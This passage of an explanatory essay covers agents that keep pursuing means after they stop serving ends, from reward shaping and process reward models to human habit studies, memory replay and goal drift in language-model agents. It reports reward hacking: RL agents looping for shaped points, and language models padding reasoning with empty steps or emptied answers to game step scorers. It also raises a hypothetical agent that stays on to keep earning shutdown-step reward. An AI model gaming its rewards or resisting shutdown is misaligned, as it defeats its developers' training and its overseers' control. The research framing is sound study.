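Something like this seems to have happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This fits the two conditions, since the agent could remain on the ladder indefinitely, while completing the level would have ended the game. A learned reward can also be wrong for other reasons. In Private Eye, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed him. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward gave the agent partial credit for almost catching the suspect,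 which they treat as a separate problem.

Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist might earn proxy reward whenever a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder spends a minute resisting the urge to wash their hands. A cured patient no longer needs therapy, so the therapist could earn the most by repeating this short exercise and never moving on to longer ones. If people wanted an agent to shut down and it earned reward for each step towards shutting down, it might stay on to keep taking those steps.

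*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an alternative that Van Roy and Marklund proposed, in which designers fit a reward function and a value function to people's choices at the same time. Some comparisons could help to separate the two. Suppose two clips both end with the agent at the key, but in one it waits at the start before walking there, and in the other it walks there first and then waits. If people had no preference between the clips, that would be evidence that they didn't want the agent to be at the key for its own sake.

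### Bonuses that cancel

Designers had already run into this problem with handwritten rewards. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that took it closer to the goal. Marklund and colleagues also mention a boat-racing game in which an agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same targets repeatedly and never finished the lap.

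An example in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), shows why an agent would do this. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The agent then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so by repeating this for long enough it can gain more than it would by going to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, going forward and back loses 2 points, and the agent has no reason to do it.

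Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general method, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number, its potential Φ, and adds a bonus to the reward for each step from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the key has a potential of 5 and everywhere else in the corridor has a potential of 0. The agent earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for walking from the start to the key. At the key, each step of waiting has a bonus of 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, and opening the chest has a bonus of −5. The agent's choices at the key are then worth:

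| Choice at the key | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Open the chest at once | 10 | 5 |
| Wait one step, then open it | 9 | 4 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | −5 |

Every choice is worth 5 less than before, so the best choice is still to open the chest at once. The reason is that the bonuses along any path cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on the first step and loses the same amount on the second. It also gains γ²Φ(s₂) on the second step and loses that on the third, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best, even if the designer chose the potentials badly. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

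If an episode can end, the final state must have a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Otherwise the agent keeps the last bonus. If entering the empty room ended the episode and the room had a potential of 20, the agent would gain 0.9 × 20 = 18 by going there and would prefer the room to the chest.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses learns the same way as an agent without them whose stored values start out equal to the potentials. So a designer who knows roughly how good each state is can safely give the agent this information as either initial values or potentials, but giving it as ordinary reward creates the incentive to stay. Klassen notes that the true values would make ideal potentials. In the corridor, these are 9 for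 the start and 10 for the key. The agent would then receive a total of 0 for each correct step and lose 1 point for each step it waited at the key, so it could choose correctly by looking only one step ahead.

The guarantee also holds if the potentials change during training, so designers can improve them as they learn more. But it ensures only that the best policy stays the same, and training may not find that policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods for adapting rewards during training and concludes that researchers still don't know how the speed of these changes affects the stability of learning.

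### Rewarding steps of reasoning

Developers of language models face the same problem when they reward individual steps of written reasoning. They often use a process reward model, a second network that scores each step, so that the language model gets feedback on its reasoning as well as its final answer.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a small model for correct answers to mathematics problems and added a score of up to 1 for each step. The score came from a process reward model. To train that model, they labelled a step as correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. They were therefore rewarding each step with an estimate of value, because the score indicated whether success was still within reach. A correct answer counted for 5 points in their setup, so six needless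 steps with high scores could outweigh it.

The model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some only a word or an emoji. After one pass through the training data, it solved 11.2% of the test problems, down from 24.9% before training. When trained with only the reward for correct answers, it solved 30.6%.

One of the researchers' remedies, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The later scores cancel, so the total reward from any step onwards equals that step's score, however many steps follow. Unlike potential-based shaping, Delta still gives more reward to steps with high scores, so it does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The model solved 30.7% of the problems with Delta, and 31.4% when the scores were also capped. The remedies prevented the damage, but for this model, adding process rewards improved the result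 by less than a percentage point over rewarding correct answers alone.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a process reward model trained on people's judgements of whether each step was correct. When they added up the rewards for the steps, training collapsed by the 25th update. The model being trained had learned to write introductory thinking steps, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it might make mistakes.

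They then scored each answer by its worst step instead of the sum. This removes the benefit of padding, because an extra good step cannot raise the minimum. But a model can still raise the minimum by leaving out risky steps. Training was stable for more than 200 updates, but by the 270th the model was giving empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The process reward model scored these highly because it scored each step without information about whether more steps would follow.

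Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems made training more stable. With these checks, the best version of one model averaged 53.3% on five sets of problems, compared with 49.3% when trained only on process rewards and 48.3% when trained only on rewards for correct answers. A small amount of reward for the actual goal therefore greatly limited the pursuit of the means.

Another approach is to reward progress instead of value. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of a correct answer, which researchers call the step's advantage. Suppose the chance is 60% and stays there when the model restates the question. A reward based on value gives that step 0.6, while a reward based on progress gives it nothing. If the next step raises the chance to 90%, its progress reward is 0.3. A step that lowers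 the chance gets a negative reward.

When Setlur and colleagues added a reward based on value, the model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and never got past this habit to find better solutions. When they rewarded progress instead, accuracy was more than 7% higher than with rewards for final answers alone, and the model needed about a sixth as much experience to reach the same accuracy. Gao and colleagues found a much smaller benefit, though they used different models and training methods.

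The result depends on whose chance of success the developers measure. Measuring the model's own progress adds nothing, because reinforcement learning already takes it into account. Setlur and colleagues therefore measured progress by how often a different policy, the prover, could finish the solution. A prover is little use if it is so strong that it can succeed from almost anywhere, or so weak that it almost always fails, because hardly any step then changes its chances.

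Progress can also be hard to detect one step at a time. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) reports that the chance of success often stays the same for many steps, because a solution may need several of them together. Most steps then receive no reward, so the model learns slowly. It proposes looking a few steps ahead for a significant change and giving the earlier steps part of the credit.

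Rewards for progress have almost the same form as potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential, but the guarantee seldom fully applies. *TACO* (2026), which rewards a model for progress when it uses tools, treats the theory only as an argument that the method is sound, partly because its measure of progress is approximate.

*SHAPE* (2026) deliberately departs from the guarantee because a reward for correct answers doesn't penalize long reasoning. It uses the shaping formula with a γ that is lower for longer steps. If γ is 0.9, a step that makes no progress loses 0.09 points when the estimated chance of success is 0.9, but only 0.01 when the chance is 0.1. The model can therefore explore with little penalty while it is far from a solution, but it loses more for needless steps as it gets closer.

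## Choosing goals by habit

The driver who takes the old turning has a habit of action. If roadworks closed that turning, the driver would have to stop and think, and would probably remember having moved. A driver who instead had a habit of choosing the goal "get to the old house" would plan the rest. With the turning closed, this driver would check the map, find a detour and still go to the old house.

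An agent can store the worth of adopting a goal much as it stores the worth of an action. It keeps a number for each goal in each kind of situation. It picks a goal with a high number, plans how to reach it, and afterwards moves the number towards the reward it earned. Suppose someone hides the key in a new place every day, so the agent from the corridor cannot store a route. It can still store that getting the key has been worth about 10. Each morning it picks that goal and works out a route, which may involve moving a ladder or going round a locked door. If someone empties the chest, the agent will still get the key just as skilfully, but it will earn no reward. This might happen even when its map of the building shows that the chest is empty, because the agent uses the map only to work out how to get the key.

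Kool and colleagues argue that people need a shortcut of this kind because they have too many possible goals to work out where each would lead. Their example is a journalist who covers different news every day. Getting interviews was a good goal yesterday and will be again today, so the journalist can choose it by its stored value. But interviewing a president takes different steps from interviewing a dissident, so the journalist has to plan the steps each time.

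### Why a stored goal looks more like an end

We usually judge someone's goal by what stays the same when their methods change. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants may have only a tendency to press. If someone removed the lever and the rat found another way to get the same food, we would be more inclined to say it was pursuing the food. An agent with a stored goal passes this test because it can change its methods completely and still head for the key.

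Better planning doesn't correct the mistake either, because the agent judges a plan by whether it gets the key. A better planner gets the useless key more reliably. If the habit is one of action instead, any planning the agent does tends to expose the error.

The key still only partly resembles an end, because its stored value falls each time the agent reaches it and gets no reward. After enough empty chests, the agent will choose something else.

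### Testing for stored goals in people

In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) looked for such stored values with a modified two-step task. In the version that Kool and colleagues describe, each round offered two of four possible actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue screen, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one. All four had the same small chance of leading to a green screen instead.

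The critical rounds were those that ended on the green screen. Suppose someone chooses action 1 to reach the blue screen, lands on green and wins money there. All four actions are equally likely to lead to green, so a planner should ignore the win when choosing the next action. Someone who stores a value for each action should become more likely to repeat action 1. But someone who stores a value for the goal of reaching blue should also become more likely to choose action 3, because it can lead to blue too.

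| How the person chooses | Action 1 after the win | Action 3 after the win |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No change | No change |
| Stored values of actions | More likely | No change |
| Stored values of goals | More likely | More likely |

In several experiments, a reward on the green screen affected people's later choices of the other action with the same goal, which is hard to explain as a habit of action. The result also bears on a wider dispute about habits. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes two competing accounts, one based on stored values and the other on sequences of actions that people run through as a unit. The second account has trouble explaining the result, because a sequence that began with action 1 would give someone no reason to choose action 3.

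The result depends on people understanding the task, and misunderstanding was a problem with the original two-step task. Someone who wrongly believed that aiming for blue improved the prize on the green screen would show the same pattern by planning. The planning was also very simple, since people only had to know which actions led to which colour. Each goal lasted only until the next screen, so the experiments show how people might select a goal but not whether they would keep it for years after it stopped being useful.

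Kool and colleagues predict that people doing this task would rely less on stored values for goals if more money were at stake.

### After the rewards stop

In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect of reward on a goal outlasts the reward. They showed 86 people clouds of moving, coloured shapes. On each trial, a symbol told people whether to judge the colour, the shape or the direction of motion. Each person earned money for 85% of correct answers under one rule and 15% under each of the other two. After almost 600 trials, people took a six-minute break and did 192 more, knowing they could no longer earn anything.

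People were still better at the rule that had paid well. Their odds of answering correctly were about 15% higher than with the other rules, and they responded about 1.7% faster. But Ballard and colleagues found no reliable loss of flexibility. While rewards were available, people were no slower to switch away from the high-paying rule than to switch between the other two. During the unpaid trials, people were not detectably worse at the other rules when they had to alternate them with the formerly high-paying one.

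So reward had a lasting effect on how well people carried out a goal, without making them rigid. The experiment doesn't show that they would have chosen the goal themselves, because a symbol determined which goal they pursued. Ballard and colleagues also point out that their rules were fixed, whereas someone with a goal of exercising can swim, run or lift weights. They tested people minutes after the rewards ended, and don't know how long the advantage would have lasted.

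### Which options come to mind

Stored values could also affect choices earlier, by determining which options a person thinks of. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value representation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose that stored values bring a few options to mind and that the person then chooses among them by planning.

Their simulations show why this could be efficient. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action in the present situation takes 1 unit, and doing it takes 25. If the agent evaluates all 1,000, it has time to do only the best one. If it relies entirely on stored values, it can act 41 times but often chooses badly. If it evaluates the five actions with the highest stored values before each choice, it can act 34 times and usually choose better. Unless stored values matched the present situation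 perfectly, the best number of actions to evaluate before each choice in these simulations was between 2 and 12.

Morris and colleagues then ran nine online experiments and analysed data from 3,972 people, having used rules set in advance to exclude about 30% of those recruited. In the first, people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind and rated how much they generally liked each one and how well it suited the situation.

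Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were ones people liked more than average and 13% were ones they liked less. Only 49% were better than average for someone with a sore mouth, and 33% were worse. But 85% of the foods people chose were better than average for a sore mouth, and how much people generally liked a food did not reliably predict whether they chose it from those that came to mind. In another experiment, how much people liked a food was a better predictor of whether it came to mind than how often they ate it.

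Researchers cannot list all the foods a person might have thought of, so Morris and colleagues also used the twelve months of the year. People first learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points. They were then told that the old points were irrelevant and asked to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. Months that had been worth more still came to mind more often, but the effect was small. In the fitted model for the first of these experiments, the odds of thinking of a month were about 1.4 times as high for a month that had been worth 12 points as for one that had been worth 1. The old points had no detectable effect on which month people chose from those that came to mind.

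People also thought of the very worst months somewhat more often than the model predicted, so high value was not the only thing that made a month come to mind. In a larger experiment with 1,787 people, half learned to associate the months with losses instead of gains. With both groups combined, people thought more often of the better months, but the effect was not detectable in the loss group by itself.

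The last two experiments asked people to think of something bad. In one, some people tried to name the dinner they would least want, while others looked for the best dinner. The first group was over six times as likely to think of a food they liked as the second group was to think of one they disliked. This may be partly because there are more liked than disliked foods to think of. The version with months avoided that problem, and its results were in the same direction, but they were significant in only one of its two rounds of data.

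These experiments tested single choices, not lasting goals. They are fairly reassuring about stale values, because people usually rejected unsuitable candidates once they considered them. But planning can only choose among options that come to mind. If a miser's stored values work the same way, he might be able to see that a holiday is worth the money and still never think of taking one.

### Models of choosing a goal

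*A goal-centric outlook on learning*, a review by Molinaro and Collins (2023), treats goal selection as a choice between options with different values. Someone might want to become a doctor because they have done well in science, because they have worked out what a doctor's salary would buy, or because their friends want to be doctors. Molinaro and Collins also note that an agent can come to prefer certain subgoals by storing the value of setting them.

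They point out that this theory can become circular, because goals also affect what people find rewarding, and they think this might help explain habits and addiction. Suppose the agent finds reaching any goal it has adopted worth 2 points, in addition to whatever the goal leads to. While the chest is full, adopting the goal of getting the key is worth 12. If someone empties the chest, the goal's value falls to 2 and stays there. The agent might then keep fetching keys if it knew of nothing better. It would still prefer the coin once it had tried it, because the coin would be worth 3 + 2 = 5. A hierarchical agent avoids the problem if it leaves the pseudo-reward for a subgoal out of the values it uses to choose between subgoals.

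*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives a formal model with two levels. At the lower level, the agent's goal g is a state. The agent receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and it learns to reach the goal as usual. At the higher level, each action is a choice of goal, which can depend on the agent's condition, including what it has learned.

If the higher level simply maximized value, the agent would keep choosing the nearest goal it could achieve. Gershman therefore proposes that it should choose the goal with the largest expected prediction error, which is the discounted sum of the TD errors it will experience on the way. If the agent's estimates stay fixed while it adds up these errors, the intermediate estimates cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and leave

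U_g(s) = V_g(s) − V̂_g(s).

V_g(s) is the value the agent will actually get by pursuing the goal from state s, and V̂_g(s) is its current estimate. Suppose a new maze has an actual value of 0.8 and the agent's estimate is 0.3. The expected prediction error is 0.5, so the maze is attractive. For a maze the agent has mastered, both values might be 0.9, so the error is 0. The error is also 0 for a maze the agent knows is impossible.

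An agent like this loses interest in whatever it has learned to achieve, which is the opposite of what the miser does. Gershman also describes a version that gives some weight to value. If value and prediction error have equal weight, the mastered maze keeps half its value, 0.45, and the new maze is worth 0.65. The agent would then return to the mastered maze when it had nothing more promising to learn.

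Even so, the agent can persist with a poor goal, because it alternates between choosing goals and pursuing them. While pursuing a goal, it can ignore everything irrelevant to it, which makes planning easier but also makes the agent less likely to notice that it should stop. Gershman argues that persistence can be useful when many goals compete for attention or rewards are rare. People do seem to persist in this way. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which people had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. When a disruption moved them closer to the other target, they typically kept going to the original one.

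Gershman's agent can therefore be rational about how to reach a goal even if the goal is poor. In another of his examples, two-year-olds watched someone squirt pretend toothpaste onto one of two toy pigs, and then cleaned that pig. They acted sensibly given a premise they had no need to question.

### Values learned from other people

In the five steps, a person first pursues something because of what it leads to. Millidge has proposed that most human values form differently. He presents this as speculation that goes well beyond current neuroscience, and he expects many of the details to be wrong.

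On his account, innate rewards such as food and water strongly guide people only while the needs they meet are pressing. Someone who is well fed and safe still has to decide what to do, and relies on ideas about what people should do. The brain acquires these ideas mainly from language and culture, by learning to predict what others say and do. Praise and blame attach reward to the ideas, and people plan how to live up to them. The ideas can also influence the brain's reward signals, so that acting on them becomes rewarding. Human values would then be only loosely tied to innate drives.

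Millidge also thinks that value spreads between ideas that people often mention together. A child who hears adults praise thrift along with honesty might come to value thrift before having any money to save. That child would never have pursued saving as a means, although the adults may have. Some misers might therefore have skipped the first of the five steps. Others might have kept a habit of thought after losing the value behind it, which Millidge considers extremely common.

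The proposal would explain why people's values often conflict and why a conversation can change them. This is weak evidence for it, because these are among the observations Millidge set out to explain, and because people who stored values only from their own experience could also end up with conflicting ones. A better test would compare people who learned from others that something was worth pursuing with people who found this out for themselves. If value learned from others has little connection to reward, the first group should be slower to give up the pursuit when it stops being rewarding.

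## Bringing stored values up to date

If an agent keeps fetching the key when its own map shows that the chest is empty, it isn't using the map to update the key's stored value. Researchers have found several ways to get artificial agents to make such updates, and people and rats seem to do something similar, partly while they rest.

### Replanning at every step

One remedy is to plan again before each step, as robot controllers often do. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, and makes a new plan from wherever it ends up.

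An agent that knows the chest is empty but plans only one step ahead will still walk to the key. At the key, one step of planning reaches the empty chest, so the agent turns back for the coin. Replanning saves it from opening the chest, but unless it also stores the result, the key's value will still be 10 tomorrow and the agent will repeat the useless walk.

### Practising with a model

Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture does store the results. As Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) explain in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, a Dyna agent makes all its choices from stored values, so it can choose quickly. Between choices, it picks a remembered place and action, uses its model to predict the reward and the next place, and updates the stored value as if this had happened.

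The order of these updates affects how many passes the agent needs. Suppose α = 1, so that each update sets the stored value equal to its target, and the model already shows the chest as empty. If the agent updates the key first, the key's value falls from 10 to 0. The start's target is then 0.9 × 0 = 0, so its value falls from 9 to 0, and one pass has corrected both. If the agent updates the start first, the start's target is still 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its value stays at 9. The key's value then falls to 0, but the agent needs a second pass to correct the start.

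The difference grows with distance. If there are ten places in a row before the key, the agent can correct all 11 values with 11 updates by working backwards from the chest. In the opposite order, it needs 11 passes. If it picks places at random, as the original Dyna did, it needs 121 updates on average, because it takes about 11 draws to pick the right place for each of the 11 corrections.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* notes that an agent using this kind of practice can adjust to a changed reward as well as one that plans, if it has enough time between choices. With too little time, it behaves like an ordinary model-free learner.

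Prioritized sweeping finds a good order by working backwards from surprises. When the agent learns that the chest is empty, the key's value is wrong by 10, so the agent updates it first. It then uses its model to find the places that lead directly to the key, and works out how wrong their values are now. The start's value is wrong by 9, so the agent updates it next. The agent always updates the place with the largest error, and stops when the remaining errors are too small to matter. In the longer corridor, this takes 11 updates.

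### Going back over old experience

Agents that learn from large stores of experience can also re-evaluate it. MuZero, for example, trains its network to copy the results of searches, but a weaker network guided the older searches. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) describes a remedy called Reanalyse. The program takes a position from an old game, searches it again with the newest network, and trains on the new result. This improves the network, so the next search of the same position can be better.

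*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as one of the main reasons MuZero can learn from relatively little experience. After 20 million frames, with 99.5% of its training targets coming from re-evaluated positions, MuZero reached a median score of about 127% across 57 Atari games, where 100% is human level. In another test, a version called MuZero Unplugged learned only from recordings of another program playing, and it matched or beat that program in 44 of 46 games.

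But Reanalyse would not help much with the emptied chest. It replaces the old search results but keeps the recorded rewards. If the recorded reward for opening the chest was 10, the model will keep learning to predict 10, and new searches will keep favouring the key. Reanalyse can therefore correct errors caused by a weaker earlier network, but not those caused by later changes in the world.

To adapt to such a change, the agent has to discard its outdated records. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* proposes discarding old records only near places where the agent has new ones. The agent first explores at random and trains a network to place situations close together if a single action leads from one to the other. Later, once it has enough records from one neighbourhood, each new record from there replaces the oldest one from that neighbourhood.

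In a small grid, this agent adapted with about 26,000 stored records. Agents that discarded their oldest records did not adapt for long, even with a store of 1.8 million. Those with the two largest stores did well for a while, once new records of the changed reward outnumbered the old ones, but got worse again as they lost their records of everywhere else. The researchers tested only changes of reward, in tasks that were easy to explore. If the routes changed as well, the agent would have to relearn which places were close together.

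Better data may not be enough to update stored values if the network has become slow to learn. Networks that train for a long time on changing tasks can lose some of their ability to learn, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity.

Re-evaluating old experience also takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022), MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours to reach a score that a one-step look-ahead method reached in 1 hour on the same hardware. The simpler method also scored higher overall, so deeper search is not always the best way to refresh stored values.

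### Revaluation in people

Gershman and colleagues designed an experiment in which people would change their minds only if they updated stored values between choices. Students first learned that picture A led to a green screen and picture B to a blue one. They then chose between the two pictures alone. A paid 2 cents and B paid 1 cent, so they soon preferred A. Next, they made choices only on the green and blue screens, where they could earn at most 2 cents on green but up to 25 cents on blue. Finally, they chose between A and B again without seeing what they earned.

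In this last phase, only the original 2 cents and 1 cent counted. A planner who understood this would keep choosing A. So would someone with only ordinary stored values, because nobody had gone from B to the blue screen and earned money there. But a Dyna learner would have used its model to raise B's value while learning about the blue screen, and would now be more likely to choose B.

In the first experiment, the share of choices for B rose from 12% to 56%. Among students who had to count tones while they learned about the later screens, it rose only from 11% to 41%. In another experiment, everyone counted tones, and half the students then rested for three minutes with piano music. Those who rested chose B 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't. Counting tones during the final choices made no detectable difference, which suggests that people had mostly updated the stored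 values before then.

The students might have chosen B because they thought the later screens still counted. But when the researchers made the instructions clearer, counting tones during the final choices again made no detectable difference. Gershman and colleagues don't regard the experiments as decisive evidence for Dyna, since other combinations of planning and stored values might also explain the results.

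If the Dyna explanation is right, revaluation cost these students money. B's new value would have been correct for a journey that continued to the blue screen, but in the last phase the journey stopped after one choice. A single stored number doesn't show which later rewards it includes, so updating it can make it wrong for the current decision.

*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018) looked for signs of such revaluation in the brain. Twenty-four people played a game as thieves, choosing first between two rooms and then between two places to look for money. After learning the game, they practised only the second choice, with three rests of 30 seconds. In some rounds, the amounts of money changed so that the other room became the better first choice.

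The picture for the first choice was a face and those for the second were scenes, or the other way round, so the researchers could use brain scans to estimate how much people reactivated memories of the first choice while they rested. In rounds where the better room had changed, people with stronger signs of reactivation were more likely to switch rooms later (a correlation of 0.54). There was no such relation in rounds where the better room stayed the same (−0.13). The signs were also stronger in the first rest than in the last, when people had got used to the new amounts.

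This fits the idea that surprises prompt people to go back over earlier choices, but it is a correlation in a small group. The scans could distinguish faces from scenes but couldn't show what people were working out. Some of this mental replay may have a different purpose. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that before a choice, people replayed possible routes more when planning was more useful. After seeing the result, they mostly replayed routes they had taken less often recently, which looked more like a way of preserving memories.

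### Which memories to replay

Rats also replay routes. Some neurons in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place. While the rat pauses or sleeps, these neurons can fire in the same order as when it ran through a maze, or in reverse.

*Exploring replay* explains a theory by Mattar and Daw about which memories an animal should replay. Each replay updates one stored value, and the replay's usefulness is its gain multiplied by its need. Gain is how much more reward the animal would earn on each visit to a place because the update changed its choice there. Need is how often the animal expects to visit that place, with later visits counting for less.

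Suppose the agent in the corridor will be at the start about five more times, ignoring the discount for later visits. If it updates the value of heading for the key, it will switch to the coin and earn 3 points instead of 0 each time, so the update is worth 5 × 3 = 15 points. If there is no coin or other option, the update is worth nothing, because the agent would make the same choice without it. According to this theory, an animal should leave some stale values alone until it has a better option.

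The theory matches some findings in rats. On a straight track, rats replayed the route in reverse more often after the reward at the end grew, and less often after it disappeared. This fits the theory if the rats had nowhere better to go.

Mattar and Daw's theory describes the best order for updating stored values but doesn't explain how the brain finds it. To follow that order, an animal would need to know what an update would change before deciding whether to make it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* proposes a simpler rule based on the layout of the environment and the animal's past experience there. In simulations, agents that followed this rule learned nearly as well as those that used the best order.

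### Language models that drift from their goals

Language-model agents can also keep pursuing a means after it has served its purpose. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents the goal of minimizing carbon emissions from a simulated fund's investments. As a step towards that goal, the agents first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. They then had to switch back and sell the stocks with high emissions.

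All four models drifted more after spending longer pursuing profit, but some drifted much more than others. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks. In general, the agents were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

The instructions were still in the agents' context, the text a model can read as it works, but far back. To test whether distance was the problem, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, and most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of such replies. They conclude that the agents were mainly copying patterns in their own past behaviour, though they consider the second test only suggestive.

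In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to newer models. When messages pressed these models to abandon their assigned goal, they hardly drifted in 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. The models tested date from 2025, and the latest ones may do better.

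Stating the goal more forcefully helps in some situations. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, telling agents that they had only one goal almost eliminated drift when messages pressed them to change course. But most agents that had to switch back from pursuing profit drifted even with this stronger wording. Menon and colleagues spelled out what the goal required by telling the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. This made GPT-5-mini stick to the goal consistently but made little difference to most other models.

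Thinking again before each action has mixed results too. When Menon and colleagues changed the assigned goal partway through, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one if it answered directly, but usually switched if it reasoned first. Reasoning did not reliably help the same model when it took over from GPT-4o mini after the goal had changed.

This kind of inertia differs from a value stored in a network's weights. The weights don't change during a run, so the pattern disappears in a new conversation. The agent can also still read its original goal and the reason for pursuing profit. A value for profit stored in the weights by training could affect every new conversation, and developers would probably need more training to remove it. Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in a prompt, so their results are weak evidence about values in the weights. Training does give models a tendency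 to repeat earlier behaviour, but in these experiments the models repeated behaviour from the context.

### Noticing that a value is out of date

Revaluation needs a trigger. In prioritized sweeping, the trigger is a surprise, so an agent that never checks the chest has no reason to start revaluing. An agent could also look for stored values that are inconsistent with one another.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates such a check with the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. If a program has stored 3, 5 and 11 as consecutive numbers, at least one must be wrong, because 3 + 5 = 8. The program can detect the error without looking at the rest of the sequence. Wentworth calls a store coherent if all its entries fit together as they should. To be coherent, stored values must satisfy the Bellman equation.

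Wentworth expects an agent to compute most of its stored values from other stored values, which saves computation but lets errors spread. In people, errors can also come from conversation. Someone who often hears that spreading a certain idea is important may come to value spreading it, even if this does nothing for their ultimate aims. A check for coherence might expose that value if it conflicted with others.

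But stale values can agree perfectly, as they did in Wentworth's number game. In the corridor, the values 9 and 10 still agree just after someone empties the chest. After one trip they are 9 and 5, and they disagree only because the agent has begun to correct them. So agreement is little evidence that the values are right, though disagreement is a useful sign that something is wrong.

Comparing the values with rewards helps only if the agent has a correct record of the rewards. Wentworth points out that any set of values fits some set of immediate rewards. For example, 9 and 10 would be the right values for an agent that earned 10 points for opening an empty chest.

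Revaluation therefore can't help if the means are rewarded directly. In the earlier example where the designer gave 2 points for each step at the key, a Dyna agent with an accurate model of the rewards would still value the key at 20. It would reach that value without first waiting at the key, and emptying the chest would not change it.

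## Whether more capable agents rely less on stored values

A faster agent can plan more in the time it has, and one with a better model of the world makes fewer mistakes when it plans. More capable agents might therefore check their means against their ends more often and drop a means once it stops helping. But greater capability also makes stored values more accurate, which gives an agent less reason to check them.

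The rule for when to plan reflects both effects. In the earlier example, the agent gave up 0.2 points by taking the time to read the notice about the chest, while trusting its stored value lost 0.15 points on average. If the agent learns to read ten times as fast, it gives up only 0.02 points by reading, so it should read the notice every day. If it also learns to recognise the days when the chest is likely to be empty, so that its stored choice is wrong 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, the expected loss from trusting that choice falls to 0.015 points, and the agent should stop reading again. If instead it becomes ten times as fast at everything, it also earns ten times as much per second, so it still gives up 0.2 points by reading.

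Most of the evidence concerns planning. How often an agent plans is a separate question from how soon it notices a stale value and whether it then wants to correct it.

### Search and training in games

The computation needed to plan further ahead grows quickly. In Wentworth's number game, the player has four choices on each turn, so looking one turn further multiplies the number of sequences by four. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about five turns further. Programs like AlphaZero look further ahead by searching selectively, using a stored policy and stored values to guide the search.

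AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, shows how much a search can add even though it depends on stored values. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program scores a move a in position s by

Q(s, a) = (1/N) Σ V(s′)

where N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and V(s′) is the network's value for each position s′ that it reached by doing so. The score is therefore an average of stored values from later in the game.

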